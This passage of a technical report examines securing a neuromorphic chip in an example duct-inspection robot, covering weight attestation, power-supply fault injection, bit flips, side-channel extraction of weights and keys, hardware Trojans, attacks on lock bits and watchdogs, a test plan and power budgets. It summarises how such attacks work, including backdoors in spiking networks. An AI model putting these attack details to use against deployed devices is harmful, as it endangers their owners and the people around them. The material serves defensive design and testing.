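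3. The device hashes each block of memory together with a new PUF response and the previous hash.
4. The verifier repeats the calculation using a copy of the correct memory and a model of the PUF. It rejects an answer that is wrong or late.

The time limit is meant to stop malware from moving around in memory during the measurement. The PUF should produce at least 5 gigabits per second, so it wouldn't slow the hashing, and the limit could be strict. Variable network delays would make the limit harder to set, but an inspector could avoid them by connecting to the duct robot with a short cable.

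This method suits a frozen network because the verifier needs an exact copy of the memory. A robot that is still learning would first have to send its current weights, which the verifier would add to its copy. A correct answer would then prove that the robot held those weights, but not that it had learned them properly.

The plan also includes encrypted weight files that only the accelerator's hardware can decrypt, so ordinary software never has access to the decrypted weights. Zhong and colleagues describe a similar protocol for a memristor neuromorphic system. The server and device identify each other through a PUF before the server sends encrypted weights. Both designs protect the weights during delivery, but on-chip learning could still change them afterward.

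Someone could also replace the neuromorphic chip and leave the microcontroller with its original key. *NEUROPULS* (2023) describes using physical unclonable functions (PUFs) to tie the project's optical and electronic chips together, so that a replacement would be detectable. *Reconfigurable Integrated Photonic Chips as Dual-Purpose Neuromorphic Accelerators and Physical Unclonable Functions* (2025) reports an experiment in which one optical chip served as both the computing hardware and the PUF, with an estimated cloning probability of one in 100 million.

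### Genuine weights can still be harmful

Attestation can show that a weight file is the one engineers approved, but not that they were right to approve it. Sorrentino and colleagues review software tests of backdoors, which make a spiking network give an attacker's chosen answer when the input contains a hidden trigger. Some of these backdoors worked up to 100% of the time and had little effect on accuracy for normal inputs. If the approved file already contained a backdoor, its hash would still match at every inspection.

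Learned weights can be harmful even when every record is genuine. If someone taps the duct robot's bumper in an open passage, the log will correctly show the signal and the resulting updates, and a replay will produce the same weights. The inspector would need other evidence, such as a map of the duct, to tell that there was no wall.

The proof also depends on the device key staying secret. VRASED's guarantees do not cover physical attacks, so someone who extracted the key through a side channel could sign false answers. Even after a correct answer, the inspector should run the network on new test recordings before sending the robot back into the ducts.

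## Testing the controls against fault injection and side-channel attacks

Someone who finds the duct robot unattended could take it to a workbench, disturb its power supply, measure its emissions and repeat each attempt thousands of times. The guarantees of VRASED and GAROTA don't cover these physical attacks, so a designer has to test for them separately. The tests should include the locks, limits, watchdog and decision module as well as the network.

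Designers have little published evidence to start from. Most of the evidence in the survey by Sorrentino and colleagues, which covers work up to June 2026, comes from simulation. The evidence is better for side channels than for faults because some teams have measured spiking networks running on FPGAs. *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* (2026) cites a demonstration of adversarial attacks on a real Loihi chip, but such attacks normally use misleading inputs rather than tampering with the hardware.

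### Disturbing the power supply

In an analog neuron the firing threshold is a voltage, and in simple designs that voltage rises and falls with the power supply. Nagarajan, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Fault Injection Attacks in Spiking Neural Networks and Countermeasures*, simulated two such neurons transistor by transistor, then applied the threshold shifts to a simulated network that was learning to recognize handwritten digits. The network reached 75.9% accuracy without the shifts. Lowering the thresholds in both neuron layers by a fifth cut accuracy by 85.65%, to about 11%, which is close to random guessing among ten digits.

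The damage depended on which neurons the disturbance reached. Weakening the circuits that feed in the input spikes reduced accuracy by less than 2%, and lowering the thresholds of the excitatory layer reduced it by 7%. Lowering the thresholds of the inhibitory layer, which makes the other neurons compete, reduced it by 84.5%. An attacker could do similar damage without knowing which neurons to target, because disturbing the power supply of the whole simulated chip reduced accuracy by 84.9%. In the duct robot, the tester should start with the inhibitory connections that stop the motors.

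Freezing the weights does not protect against a fault that lowers a neuron's threshold. The neuron from the first section, with a weight of 0.5, fires on the third step when its threshold is 1 and on the second when its threshold drops to 0.8. Weight bounds can fail too. With a threshold of 1, a cap of 0.9 on the synapse opposing the obstacle stop was just low enough to keep the motor off, because the potential could approach 1 but never exceed it. With a threshold of 0.8, the motor starts on the sixteenth step. Keeping it off at this threshold would require lowering the cap to 0.88.

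Learning can make a temporary fault permanent. Nagarajan and colleagues lowered the network's thresholds for only a quarter of its training, and accuracy still fell by 28% to 32%. A robot that learns during a power supply disturbance could likewise keep the effect in its weights after the supply recovers. It should therefore stop learning as soon as it detects an abnormal supply, and return to its last tested weights.

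The simulations covered several defenses:

| Defense | Effect in simulation | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| Input driver with a constant output | Input spikes keep their size when the supply changes | 3% more power |
| Fixed voltage reference for the thresholds | Thresholds vary by about 0.56% at most | 65% more area with 100 neurons per layer, less in a larger network |
| Comparator with a fixed reference inside each neuron | Threshold no longer follows the supply | 11% more power |
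| Larger transistors in each neuron | Worst accuracy loss falls from 85.65% to 3.49% | 25% more power |
| Dummy neuron that detects disturbances | Its spike count changes when the supply does | About 1% more power and area |

Changing the learning rate, trace decay or number of neurons also helped, but only against the two mildest attacks, which had degraded performance by less than 3%.

The dummy neuron receives a steady train of input spikes, so its output count over a fixed period should never change. In the simulation, an input spike arrived every 200 nanoseconds and the counting period was 100 milliseconds, or 500,000 input spikes. A one-microsecond disturbance would affect only five. The dummy neuron should therefore detect a sustained supply fault, but it would probably miss a very short disturbance, which may be enough to corrupt a lock.

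Chips such as Loihi and ReckOn store thresholds as digital numbers, which don't shrink when the supply voltage drops. A disturbance in these chips is more likely to flip a bit or make a calculation finish too late, and Nagarajan and colleagues' simulations don't cover either fault.

### Flipping bits in memory

The weight limiter in SoftSNN limits the damage from random bit flips because they tend to produce unusually large weights, but an attacker can choose flips that stay within the permitted range. Sorrentino and colleagues describe a test on a conventional network in which changing a few selected weight bits planted a backdoor like those in the previous section. The duct robot's stored test recordings would not reveal such a change, and neither would a hash calculated only at start-up. To detect it, the robot would have to rehash its frozen weights at intervals, such as whenever it stops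 to test its chip.

An attacker may be able to flip bits in a memristive array without any equipment, because writing to a cell heats it and some of the heat reaches its neighbors. In NeuroHammer, a simulation that the survey reviews, repeated writes flipped 70% of the targeted bits in fewer than 10,000 accesses. Nobody has confirmed this on a physical array, and the result depends strongly on the cells' spacing and materials.

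If the effect is real, an attacker might cause it through learning alone, by sending feedback that makes one synapse change repeatedly. Ordinary learning is much less likely to cause it. A synapse that changes 1,000 times an hour reaches 10,000 writes in ten hours, but the heat has time to escape in the 3.6 seconds between writes. The hourly allowance for weight changes described earlier would therefore help prevent this attack, provided it also limits bursts. The separate arrays recommended earlier for frozen and plastic weights would also help.

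A follow-up simulation applied the same kind of fault to a whole computer. One flipped bit in a cache corrupted an RSA digital signature, and the faulty signature revealed the secret key. A robot that signs its logs should therefore check each signature with its public key before releasing it.

Some defenses correct errors instead of preventing them. The survey describes a design for resistive and ferroelectric memory that adds two checksum blocks to the array and recovers over 90% of the lost accuracy. Spyrou and colleagues tripled the output neurons of their networks and took a majority vote. Both methods suit accidental faults, but an attacker who can choose which bits to flip may also alter the checksum, and a power supply disturbance can upset all three copies of a neuron at once.

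*Hardware-Aware Model Inversion in Memristive Spiking Neural Networks* (2026) also points out that fault studies mostly measure whether a network still gives correct answers, and seldom whether a fault makes secret information easier to extract. A tester should therefore repeat at least some side-channel measurements while the chip is disturbed.

### Reading weights and keys from outside

An attacker can exploit a side channel by predicting the chip's emissions for each possible value of a weight and checking which prediction best fits the measurements. Probst, Brosch and Sigl (2025), in *Side-Channel Analysis of Integrate-and-Fire Neurons Within Spiking Neural Networks*, used this principle on an FPGA to recover both the weights and the thresholds of a spiking network. Another FPGA study in Sorrentino and colleagues' survey used power measurements to identify the type of neuron, the number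 of neurons firing and whether synapses were excitatory or inhibitory.

Stolen weights wouldn't by themselves make the duct robot unsafe, but someone with an exact copy of the network could take as long as they needed to search for an arrangement of objects that it fails to recognize as an obstacle. A stolen device key would do more harm because it would undermine the attestation described in the previous section.

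Freezing may make the weights easier to steal, because an attacker can average many measurements of a weight that doesn't change. Random noise in the average shrinks with the square root of the number of measurements, so 10,000 measurements reduce it a hundredfold. If the network is still learning, a weight may change before the attacker has enough data. This is an inference, since Probst and colleagues attacked a network with trained weights and didn't compare it with one that was learning.

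Probst and colleagues tested two defenses, shuffling and masking, and found limits to both. With shuffling, the chip processes the synapses in a random order, so an attacker doesn't know which weight it is using at a given moment. With masking, the chip splits each number into random parts that add up to it and calculates with each part separately. A weight of 50 might become 17 and 33 one time and −40 and 90 the next. Masking works well for adding up inputs, but comparing the total with a threshold is harder because the result depends on all the parts together.

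#### Analog and flexible circuits

The evidence on analog memory comes mostly from simulation. Sapui (2026), in *Physical Security of Emerging AI Hardware Accelerators*, simulated arrays that combine an input with a secret key inside the memory. The simulations included manufacturing variation and measurement noise. Recovering the key took an average of 47 measurements with phase-change memory, 211 with resistive memory and 322 with ordinary digital memory, so a designer shouldn't count on noise in analog devices to hide a key.

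Sapui then protected the resistive design in two ways, with masking and with a second array that held the opposite of every bit to keep total power use nearly constant. The simulated attack failed against each, even with a million measurements per design. The second array doubles the number of memory columns, and manufacturing differences between the two halves would still leak a little information.

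Scrambling the stored weights with a fixed secret pattern is weaker. The survey describes an algorithmic attack that was tried on 176 versions of such schemes for in-memory computing and undid 90% of them within 1,000 seconds.

In *FlexSpy*, Sapui, Pal and Tahoori studied spiking circuits printed on thin, flexible material for uses such as wearable health monitors. These circuits have little shielding, and their parts often share one supply line. The researchers simulated the supply current and used it to infer the class of the input, with a score of 0.91 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect), and to estimate how busy each layer was. They didn't try to recover individual weights, but in a health monitor the class of the input may itself be private information.

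Slightly randomizing the spike times and adding balancing currents reduced the leakage by 38% to 70% and increased power use by at most 9%. Accuracy fell by no more than half a percentage point, but the test network wasn't learning. On a chip that uses spike-timing-dependent plasticity, random shifts in spike times would also change the weight updates, so an engineer would have to repeat the learning tests with the defense switched on. An inspector also couldn't replay the learning exactly unless the robot logged the shifts.

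Secrets can also leave physical traces in ordinary memory. Sorrentino and colleagues cite measurements on several commercial devices in which transistors aged differently depending on the bits they stored, and the pattern showed up when the power came back on. A key kept in the same memory cells throughout a robot's working life could leave such a trace. The robot could keep the key in working memory only while signing, or regularly invert the stored bits so that the cells age evenly.

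### Trojans built into the chip

All the attacks so far start with a chip that no one tampered with during design or manufacturing. A hardware Trojan is a malicious change made at one of those stages, and it stays inactive until a particular event triggers it.

*Input-Triggered Hardware Trojan Attack on Spiking Neural Networks* (Raptis, Kling and colleagues, 2025) describes a hardware Trojan hidden in a single neuron. After a specially prepared input, the neuron fires continuously, regardless of later inputs. In simulation, attacking the most vulnerable neuron in a digit-recognition network reduced accuracy by 89 percentage points. The researchers also built a working version on an FPGA, in a network that recognizes the suits of playing cards. Its accuracy dropped from 85% to 25% because it answered "hearts" every time.

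The Trojan would be hard to find. It used 0.138% more of the FPGA's logic and 0.028% more power, and it did nothing during normal tests. Raptis and colleagues estimate that covering every possible short trigger for their digit network would take about 18 million test inputs. Generating one input took them two minutes, so generating them all would take one computer about 70 years. Testing only the most critical neurons would be quicker but could miss the Trojan. Photographing the chip's layers means opening the chip, which destroys it, and comparing its power use with that of a clean chip requires a chip the customer already trusts.

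In their scenario, the attacker is the company that supplies the chip and also trains the customer's network on its own computers. Training the network elsewhere would make the attack harder, because the attacker needs the trained network to prepare the input. But it wouldn't remove the Trojan, and someone might still obtain the weights through a side channel.

Whoever trains the network also needs scrutiny. Sorrentino and colleagues describe an FPGA experiment in which maliciously trained weights made a conventional network's answers easier to infer from its power use. The attack added no hardware, so inspecting the chip would not reveal it.

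Several of the earlier controls wouldn't catch a Trojan. Attestation would report the approved weights and rules, because the Trojan changes neither. A spike counter should detect a neuron that never stops firing, but Raptis and colleagues point out that the attacker could send the counter a false signal. The supplier could also build a way around the learning lock. The safest arrangement is therefore to put the decision module, the fallback controller and the motor switch on a separate chip from a different supplier. A Trojan in the neural chip could then stop the duct robot from doing its job, but the robot would still brake for a wall.

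### Attacking the safeguards themselves

No one seems to have published an attempt to disturb a learning lock, weight limiter, watchdog or decision module on a neuromorphic chip. The closest evidence comes from similar circuits in conventional hardware.

#### Lock bits

Sapui attacked a commercial magnetic memory chip, a non-volatile type, by briefly disturbing its power supply while it was storing encryption keys. The processor on the same board kept running normally. In 42 of 50 attempts, the stored key had an error that survived at least five power cycles and disappeared only when the processor rewrote the correct data. Most errors affected one to three bits in a single byte. The same attack might also open a lock stored in this kind of memory, since the memory cells would be the same, but this is an inference.

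Given this pattern of errors, such a lock could use a whole byte, with locked and unlocked values that differ in all eight bits. If the circuit treated every other value as locked, an error of one to three bits could never open the lock. About 6% of Sapui's attempts damaged several neighboring bytes, so the chip should store a second copy elsewhere in memory. Errors were also up to three times as likely in one direction as in the other. The designer should measure this difference for the chosen memory and pick the values so that the more likely error closes the lock.

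The main danger for lock bits in ordinary registers is the skipped start-up instruction mentioned in the first section. Nagarajan and colleagues cite earlier work in which supply disturbances disrupted popular microcontrollers from STMicroelectronics and Texas Instruments. A circuit that starts locked avoids this danger, because a skipped instruction leaves it locked. If the circuit starts unlocked, the motor switch should stay off until a separate circuit has confirmed that the lock is closed.

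#### Comparators and stored limits

The tester should check that every voltage monitor has its own fixed reference. One of Nagarajan and colleagues' neurons took its threshold from a voltage divider on the supply, so the threshold moved whenever the supply did. A low-voltage detector built the same way, and set to trip when the supply falls below 90% of its reference, would never trip because the reference would fall in the same proportion.

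A digital limiter's weak point is the register that holds the limit. Suppose the ceiling of 0.52 from the first section is stored as 66 on a scale where 128 stands for 1. Flipping a single bit can change 66 to 98, which raises the ceiling to 0.77 for every synapse that shares the register. The designer could store a second copy of the limit with every bit inverted, and have the circuit stop learning if the two copies are no longer exact inverses.

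#### The watchdog's clock

An attacker who slows the watchdog's clock lengthens its timeout. With a normal clock, the duct robot's timeout is 0.2 seconds and the robot stops well short of the wall. At half speed the timeout becomes 0.4 seconds and the robot stops 2.8 centimeters from the wall, slightly inside its 3-centimeter gap. Below about 37% of normal speed, it hits the wall. A tester can measure this by slowing the clock, hanging the software on purpose and timing how long the motors take to switch off. The second clock recommended earlier for the decision module would also help, if a disagreement between the two clocks cuts motor power.

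#### The decision module

In the decision module, a corrupted setting is more dangerous than a corrupted reading because it persists until something rewrites it. Suppose the module stores distances in millimeters and a bit flip turns a reading of 70 into 198. The module lets the network keep driving, but a new reading arrives 20 milliseconds later, after the robot has moved only 4 millimeters. If the flip instead changes the stored switching distance from 74 to 10, the fallback controller doesn't take over until the robot is 1 centimeter from the wall, and the robot hits it at about 0.17 meters per second, nearly its full speed. The module should therefore reload its settings from protected memory in every cycle, or keep two copies and compare them.

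Requiring two decision modules to agree before the network may drive would be safer than relying on one. A disturbance in the power supply might still cause the same error in both, so the second module should calculate slightly later, store its numbers in a different form and have its own power regulator.

### A test plan based on access and budget

Sorrentino and colleagues found no widely accepted threat model or set of benchmarks for neuromorphic security, so designers have to write their own test plan. The table starts with the attackers who need the fewest resources, and each row assumes the device has passed the tests in the rows above.

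| Attacker's access | Resources | What to test | What the device must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surroundings only | Everyday objects and patience | Blocked sensors, repeated bumper taps, inputs that cause unusually many spikes | Keep its weights within bounds and brake on time |
| Software on the microcontroller | A laptop or a faulty update | Writes to locks, limits and weights; rapid writes to one memory cell; repeated resets | Refuse every write and keep learning locked |
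| The outside of the device for an hour | Hand tools, a heater and an adjustable power supply | Low and unstable supply, heat, cold, exposed debugging ports | Keep working, reset cleanly or enter safe mode |
| The whole device for weeks | Ordinary electronics equipment | Short supply and clock disturbances during start-up, learning and saving; leakage of weights and keys | Never run the motors with a control open, and keep its key secret |
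| The bare chip | A specialist laboratory with lasers and probes | Local faults in each lock, limiter and decision module | Stay safe after any single fault |
| The design or factory | A supplier or someone inside it | A neural chip that gives the worst possible outputs | Stop safely using parts from another supplier |

Inputs that cause many spikes belong in the first row because they can slow a device down. In one study in the survey, altered inputs produced 1.7 to 2.5 times as many spikes and made processing take up to 2.3 times as long. At that upper limit, the duct robot's 20-millisecond cycle would take 46 milliseconds. The watchdog wouldn't trigger, because its timeout is 0.2 seconds, so the tester has to check that the decision module still runs every 20 milliseconds.

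Much of the testing can start before the chip is made. If the locks, limits and other control settings take up 200 bits, an engineer can flip each bit in turn on an FPGA version of the design and observe the effect. Covering every pair of bits takes 19,900 runs, or about five and a half hours at one run a second. Covering every group of three takes about 15 days. These runs show which errors are dangerous, but finding out how easily a real disturbance would cause them requires testing several samples of the fabricated chip at different temperatures.

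The tester should sort the results by whether the device ignored the disturbance, reset, entered safe mode or kept running with a control disabled. Only the last is a safety failure, although someone who can reset a robot repeatedly can keep it from finishing its inspection.

A clean result is weaker evidence of security here than in a test for accidental faults. As with the 300 test recordings earlier, 300 disturbances that all fail to open a lock don't rule out a 1% success rate. At that rate, an attacker who tries once a second would have a 95% chance of getting in within five minutes. An attacker will also look for the most effective disturbance, which the tester may never have tried.

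The reset counter described earlier can limit the number of attempts. If the device locks itself after five abnormal resets until a technician arrives, the attacker's chance of success falls to about 5%. The start-up code has to record each attempt before it checks anything else, or the attacker could cut the power just before the failure is recorded. Locking the device also makes it easier for someone to put it out of service on purpose, which is acceptable for a duct robot but not for a pacemaker. A pacemaker would have to lock its learning and continue in its safe mode.

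How far down the table to test depends on what an attacker could gain. For a single duct robot, the first four rows are probably enough. A manufacturer with thousands of robots should also consider the specialist laboratory, because if all the robots shared a key, extracting it from one stolen robot might be worth the expense. Giving each robot its own key limits the loss to the stolen robot.

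## Counting the power and chip area the controls take

Every control described so far uses some of the robot's battery, chip area or time. To decide which ones the duct robot can afford, a designer needs a budget. Power is the easiest part to add up:

P = P₀ + P_on + E₁·f₁ + E₂·f₂ + … − P_saved

P₀ is the power the device uses without controls, and P_on is the power the always-on controls use. Each occasional check adds its energy per run, E, multiplied by the number of runs per second, f. P_saved is the power saved by switching something off, such as the learning engine. Dividing the battery's energy by the total power P gives the running time.

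Chip area, added delay and lost accuracy need their own lines in the budget, because they can't be converted into watts.

### A month on a coin cell

Suppose the duct robot's neuromorphic chip and sensors use 1 milliwatt (mW) on average and run from a coin cell separate from the motors' battery. Panasonic's *CR2032* (2026) lists a common coin cell at 3 volts and 225 milliamp-hours, or 675 milliwatt-hours. At 1 mW, the cell lasts 675 hours, about 28 days.

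| Power added by the controls | Battery life |
|---|---|
| None | 28.1 days |
| 1% | 27.8 days (7 hours less) |
| 25% | 22.5 days |
| 89.8% | 14.8 days |
| 356% | 6.2 days |

The last two percentages are the extra energy that Sorrentino and colleagues list for two ways of hiding an accelerator's weights from power measurements. They come from *Securing Weights of CIM-Based Neural Networks Against Power Analysis Attacks* (Mir, Aljuffri and colleagues, 2026). The accelerator computes inside ordinary digital memory and doesn't use spikes. The survey describes the evidence as a simulation of the circuit's logic gates in a 40-nanometer process, so the percentages aren't measurements from a fabricated chip.

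A percentage from one circuit doesn't apply to another. The table applies each percentage to the whole device, although the researchers measured or simulated it on a particular block. The table therefore shows only whether the time lost to a control is likely to be hours, days or weeks.

The 28-day estimate is also optimistic. Panasonic rates the cell for a continuous drain of 0.2 milliamps, or 0.6 mW, and it may not deliver its full capacity to a device that draws 1 mW. Murata's *Coin manganese dioxide lithium batteries* (2019) lists a cell of the same diameter that can supply up to 3 milliamps continuously. That cell holds slightly less energy, so it would run the 1 mW device for 25 days.

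### Why always-on circuits matter most in an idle device

Many unattended devices sleep most of the time. Suppose a chip uses 1 mW while working and 5 microwatts (µW) while asleep, and works 1% of the time. Its average power is about 15 µW, and the coin cell would last just over five years if it didn't age.

An always-on control that draws 10 µW would cut this to about three years. A control that adds 25% to the chip's power but sleeps whenever the chip does would add 2.5 µW on average, leaving about 4.4 years. On a chip that never slept, the second control would draw more power than the first, adding 25% to the chip's power compared with 1%.

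Better sleep modes increase the share of a device's power that an always-on control takes. Cox (2026) reports a company claim in *Innatera's Pulsar Delivers Brain-Inspired Computing to Power-Constrained Edge AI Devices* that a Pulsar chip extends a video doorbell's battery life from 3 months to 18, because the camera and main processor stay off until a radar sensor detects a person. If the battery is the same, average power has fallen to a sixth, so an always-on control that used to add 3% would now add 18%.

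### A watchdog and its oscillator

Texas Instruments sells a separate watchdog timer, the TPL5010, that draws 35 nanoamps at 2.5 volts, or about 0.09 µW. Adding it would shorten the coin cell's 28-day life by less than four minutes.

Servicing the timer can use far more power than running it. With the duct robot's 0.2-second timeout, the microcontroller has to signal the timer at least five times a second. If the microcontroller sleeps between signals and each wake-up takes a millisecond at 10 mW, the wake-ups use an average of 50 µW, more than 500 times as much as the timer. This hardly matters while the robot is driving, because the microcontroller is awake anyway.

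A parked robot could use a much longer timeout. A resistor sets the TPL5010's interval, anywhere from 0.1 seconds to two hours, so software can't lengthen it. A designer could add a second timer, drawing another 0.09 µW, that takes over when the motors have no power.

### Error-correcting memory

Trikarenos, a fabricated microcontroller for small satellites, stores each 32-bit word of data in 39 bits (Rogenmoser and Benini, 2023). The seven extra bits let the memory correct one wrong bit in each word and detect two. A circuit called a scrubber reads through the memory and repairs errors before a second one can appear in the same word.

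The extra bits add 22% to the memory. ReckOn has 138 kilobytes, so it would need another 30 kilobytes. Judging by the area of Trikarenos's memory, they would take up about 0.05 square millimeters, or 12% of ReckOn's core.

Rogenmoser and Benini don't separately report the power used by error correction, but leakage gives a rough idea. *A 28-nm Convolutional Neuromorphic Processor Enabling Online Learning with Spike-Based Retinas* (2020) reports 61 µW of leakage power for the SPOON design. If all of that leakage came from memory, 22% more memory would leak another 13 µW. The circuits that encode and check the data would add to this.

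Error correction can also slow learning. Four 8-bit weights fit in one 32-bit word, and its error-correction bits depend on all four. To change one weight, Trikarenos's memory would have to read the word, recalculate those bits and write everything back, which takes an additional clock cycle. Reading a weight takes no extra time.

### A hash engine

The power that hashing uses depends mostly on how often the device does it. *An Energy-Efficient Reconfigurable DTLS Cryptographic Engine for End-to-End Security in IoT Applications* (2019) describes a circuit that encrypts and authenticates messages using 0.89 nanojoules per byte. Hashing should use roughly that much energy or less, so each check of ReckOn's 132,000 one-byte weights would take about 117 microjoules, not counting the energy to read them from memory.

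The hardware is over 100 times more energy-efficient than software, according to *An Energy-Efficient Reconfigurable DTLS Cryptographic Engine for Securing Internet-of-Things Applications* (2019), a longer paper on the design.

| How often the device checks its weights | Average power in hardware | Average power in software, at 100 times the energy |
|---|---|---|
| Every hour | 0.03 µW | 3.3 µW |
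| Every minute | 2 µW | 196 µW |
| Every second | 117 µW | 11.7 mW |

A robot that checks its weights once an hour can do so in software, but one that checks every minute needs the hardware, because software checks would use a fifth of the 1 mW power budget.

A dedicated hash circuit could use even less energy. *SecDDR* (2022), a design for protecting computer memory, cites one that occupies 0.0625 square millimeters in a 45-nanometer process and draws 50 mW at 1.4 gigahertz. At a typical 64 clock cycles per 64-byte block, the whole check would use under 5 microjoules. But 50 mW is far more than the Panasonic cell's rated drain, and the resulting dip in voltage could cause a fault, so the circuit should run more slowly or draw on a small capacitor. It should also be powered off between checks, because none of these papers gives its leakage.

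Signing the robot's log also takes little power. The main calculation in an elliptic-curve signature uses 6.3 microjoules on the encryption engine, so one signature a minute adds about 0.1 µW.

### A sleeping fallback controller

The fallback controller's sleep power is the most important figure missing from this budget. None of the studies here measures a microcontroller in deep sleep that can wake quickly enough to stop a robot. Trikarenos is no substitute because it draws 4.9 mW when idle, including 2.4 mW of leakage. Adding that idle power to the 1 mW device would cut its battery life to less than five days.

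The designer would have to measure how much power the chosen microcontroller draws while asleep, with its wake-up sensor connected, because every microwatt takes about 40 minutes off the 28 days. The stops themselves hardly matter, since a controller that draws 10 mW for the 0.4 seconds each stop takes, ten times a day, averages less than 0.5 µW.

### Triple redundancy

Trikarenos has three processor cores that can run the same program in lockstep, carrying out each step together, while a voting circuit passes on the majority result. In Rogenmoser and Benini's measurements, the chip drew 15.7 mW in this mode and 10.3 mW with one core working, so redundancy raised power use by 52%. The increase was less than the 200% that two extra cores might suggest, because all three share the memory and the rest of the chip.

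Rogenmoser, Wiese and colleagues (2024) tested how well this protection works in *Trikarenos*, a later paper on the same chip. They exposed the chip to neutron and proton beams, and the scrubber corrected every fault in the protected memory. They also simulated faults throughout the design, and the chip still gave correct results for all the faults in the three cores and for 99.1% of faults overall. The remaining failures came from parts with no protection, such as the connections between cores and memory.

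Putra and colleagues compared running a whole neural network three times with using SoftSNN, their circuit for limiting weights and silencing faulty neurons. In their 65-nanometer synthesis, the three runs tripled both energy and delay, while SoftSNN used less than 1.6 times the original energy and added less than 6% to the delay.

Even that would be a lot for a control that only limits learning. Putra and colleagues put a comparator at each of 65,536 synapses to catch faults in the stored weights. A limiter that checks each new weight on its way into memory might need only one comparator per write port, but it would miss bits that flip after the weight is stored. No one seems to have published how much power such a limiter uses.

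Redundancy takes less power and chip area if it covers only the most important parts. Spyrou and colleagues tripled the output neurons, which Sorrentino and colleagues report were 0.57% of the neurons in one network and 0.04% in the other. The equivalent for the duct robot is to triple the bits that hold its locks and limits. If there are 200 such bits, this adds 400, compared with about 240,000 extra bits for error correction across ReckOn's memory.

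### Side-channel masking

Hiding weights and keys from power measurements usually takes more power and chip area than any other protection. The table compares masking with methods that need less, such as shuffling the calculations or evening out power use.

| Protection | Evidence | Area overhead | Energy or power overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced paths in an in-memory accelerator | 40 nm simulation | 44% | 89.8% |
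| Stronger, "glitch-aware" protection of the same accelerator | 40 nm simulation | 214% | 356% |
| Random order and balanced counting in one small circuit | 40 nm implementation, attacked on an FPGA | 37% | 51.2% |
| Conventional masking of the same small circuit | 40 nm implementation | 470% | 683% |
| Masked neural-network accelerator | 28 nm chip | 64% | 5.5× |
| Masking and cryptographic instructions in a processor | FPGA | Not comparable | 1.78% |

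*Make it Darker* (Mir, El Arrassi and colleagues, 2026) describes the small circuit, which counts the results from an in-memory network with one-bit weights. An attacker needed 4,500 power measurements to recover weights without protection, but a million weren't enough once the new protection was added.

The unprotected circuit uses 61.7 µW. The new protection therefore adds about 32 µW and conventional masking about 420 µW, or 3% and 42% of the duct robot's 1 mW. Protecting ten of these circuits on a chip would add ten times as much power.

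*CryptRISC* (2026), the processor in the last row, has the opposite problem. Its overhead is only 1.78%, but the processor draws about 2 watts, so the addition is 37 mW, which is 37 times what the duct robot's chip and sensors use.

Results from fabricated chips are no more encouraging. *A Threshold-Implementation-Based Neural-Network Accelerator Securing Model Parameters And Inputs* reports the 5.5-fold energy overhead in the table, for a chip that withstood more than two million measurements. *Secure Digital In-Memory Compute for Machine Learning Applications* (Ashok, 2024) reports that a protected in-memory chip performed one-thirteenth as many operations per joule as the unprotected version and was about six times slower for the same area.

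Some methods use less energy but protect less. Sorrentino and colleagues describe a simulated design for ferroelectric memory that disguises only the writes. Its two versions add 0.2% and 7.1% to energy use. They make an attacker search through 21 to 33 times as many possibilities, but they don't stop an attack.

### Added delay and lost accuracy

The duct robot has 20 milliseconds for each control cycle. If its network takes 8 milliseconds, SoftSNN's extra 6% fits easily, but running the network three times takes 24 milliseconds and misses the deadline. Trikarenos's lockstep normally adds no delay. After an error, the cores need up to 700 clock cycles to recover, or about 3 microseconds at full speed.

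Mir and colleagues' protected counter added no delay but lowered accuracy by 0.48%. If that means one more wrong answer in about 200, a robot making 50 decisions a second would make an extra mistake every four seconds on average. A decoder would avoid the loss of accuracy but take up some extra chip area.

### What switching learning off saves

Online learning adds 16.8% to SPOON's power and 11.8% to its area. If the same proportion applied to the duct robot's 1 mW, powering down the learning engine would save up to 144 µW and extend the coin cell's life from 28 days to nearly 33. The engine would still take up chip area, and the power switch would leak a little current.

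Learning takes a larger share of the power on ReckOn, where it more than doubles consumption. Frenkel and Indiveri report that each time step uses 0.6 to 42 nanojoules without learning and 1.5 to 178 with it, so the saving from turning learning off depends heavily on the task. On Loihi 2, as described earlier, even running the learning phase less often saved a lot of energy.

These savings can offset the power that several controls use. A watchdog, a hardware hash every minute and error-correcting memory together need about 15 µW. Based on SPOON's figures, the robot saves that much if its learning engine is off 11% of the time. If the engine is always off, the coin cell lasts about 32 days, four days longer than in a robot that never stops learning and has no controls.

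### Ranking the controls for the duct robot

Ranking controls by protection per microwatt takes some judgment because protection has no common unit. The table gives most weight to preventing collisions and harmful learning. It also shows how the order changes if the chip and sensors use 10 mW or 1 watt instead of 1 mW. This comparison assumes that the memory to be hashed stays the same size and that overheads given as percentages grow with the device.

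| Control | Rank and added power at 1 mW | At 10 mW | At 1 W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powering down the learning engine | 1st: saves 0.14 mW | 1st: saves 1.4 mW | 1st: saves 144 mW |
| Separate watchdog timer | 2nd: 0.09 µW | 2nd: 0.09 µW | 2nd: 0.09 µW |
| Hardware hash every minute | 3rd: 2 µW | 3rd: 2 µW | 3rd: 2 µW |
| Error-correcting memory (estimate) | 4th: 13 µW | 4th: 0.13 mW | 5th: 13 mW |
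| Weight limiter at every synapse | 5th: up to 0.6 mW | 6th: up to 6 mW | 6th: up to 600 mW |
| Running the network three times | 6th: 2 mW | 7th: 20 mW | 7th: 2 W |
| Fallback controller in lockstep, always awake | 7th: 15.7 mW | 5th: 15.7 mW | 4th: 15.7 mW |
| Balanced paths to hide the weights | 8th: 0.9 mW | 8th: 9 mW | 8th: 898 mW |
| Sleeping fallback controller | No figure | No figure | No figure |

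The fallback controller compares better for larger networks because its power doesn't depend on the size of the network. When the network draws more than about 8 mW, the controller uses less power than running the network three times. It also protects against more errors, since identical copies of a network make the same mistakes. For a network that draws 1 watt, the controller uses about as much power as error correction and adds 1.6% to the total.

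Hiding the weights ranks last because it does little for the robot's safety. It would rank higher for a health monitor that holds private data, or for a manufacturer worried about copying. If the fallback controller needed only a few microwatts while asleep, it would probably rank third, just ahead of the hash.

The larger devices also need different batteries. Even Murata's cell can't quite supply 10 milliwatts continuously, and supplying 1 watt would take 333 milliamps, nearly seven times the cell's maximum for a three-second pulse.

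The duct robot already has a second battery for its motors, and it needs its fallback controller only when the motors have power. If the wheels use 1 watt, running the controller from that battery adds 1.6% to the battery's load while the robot is moving and nothing while it is parked. The controller would still need the separate regulator and small energy store described earlier.
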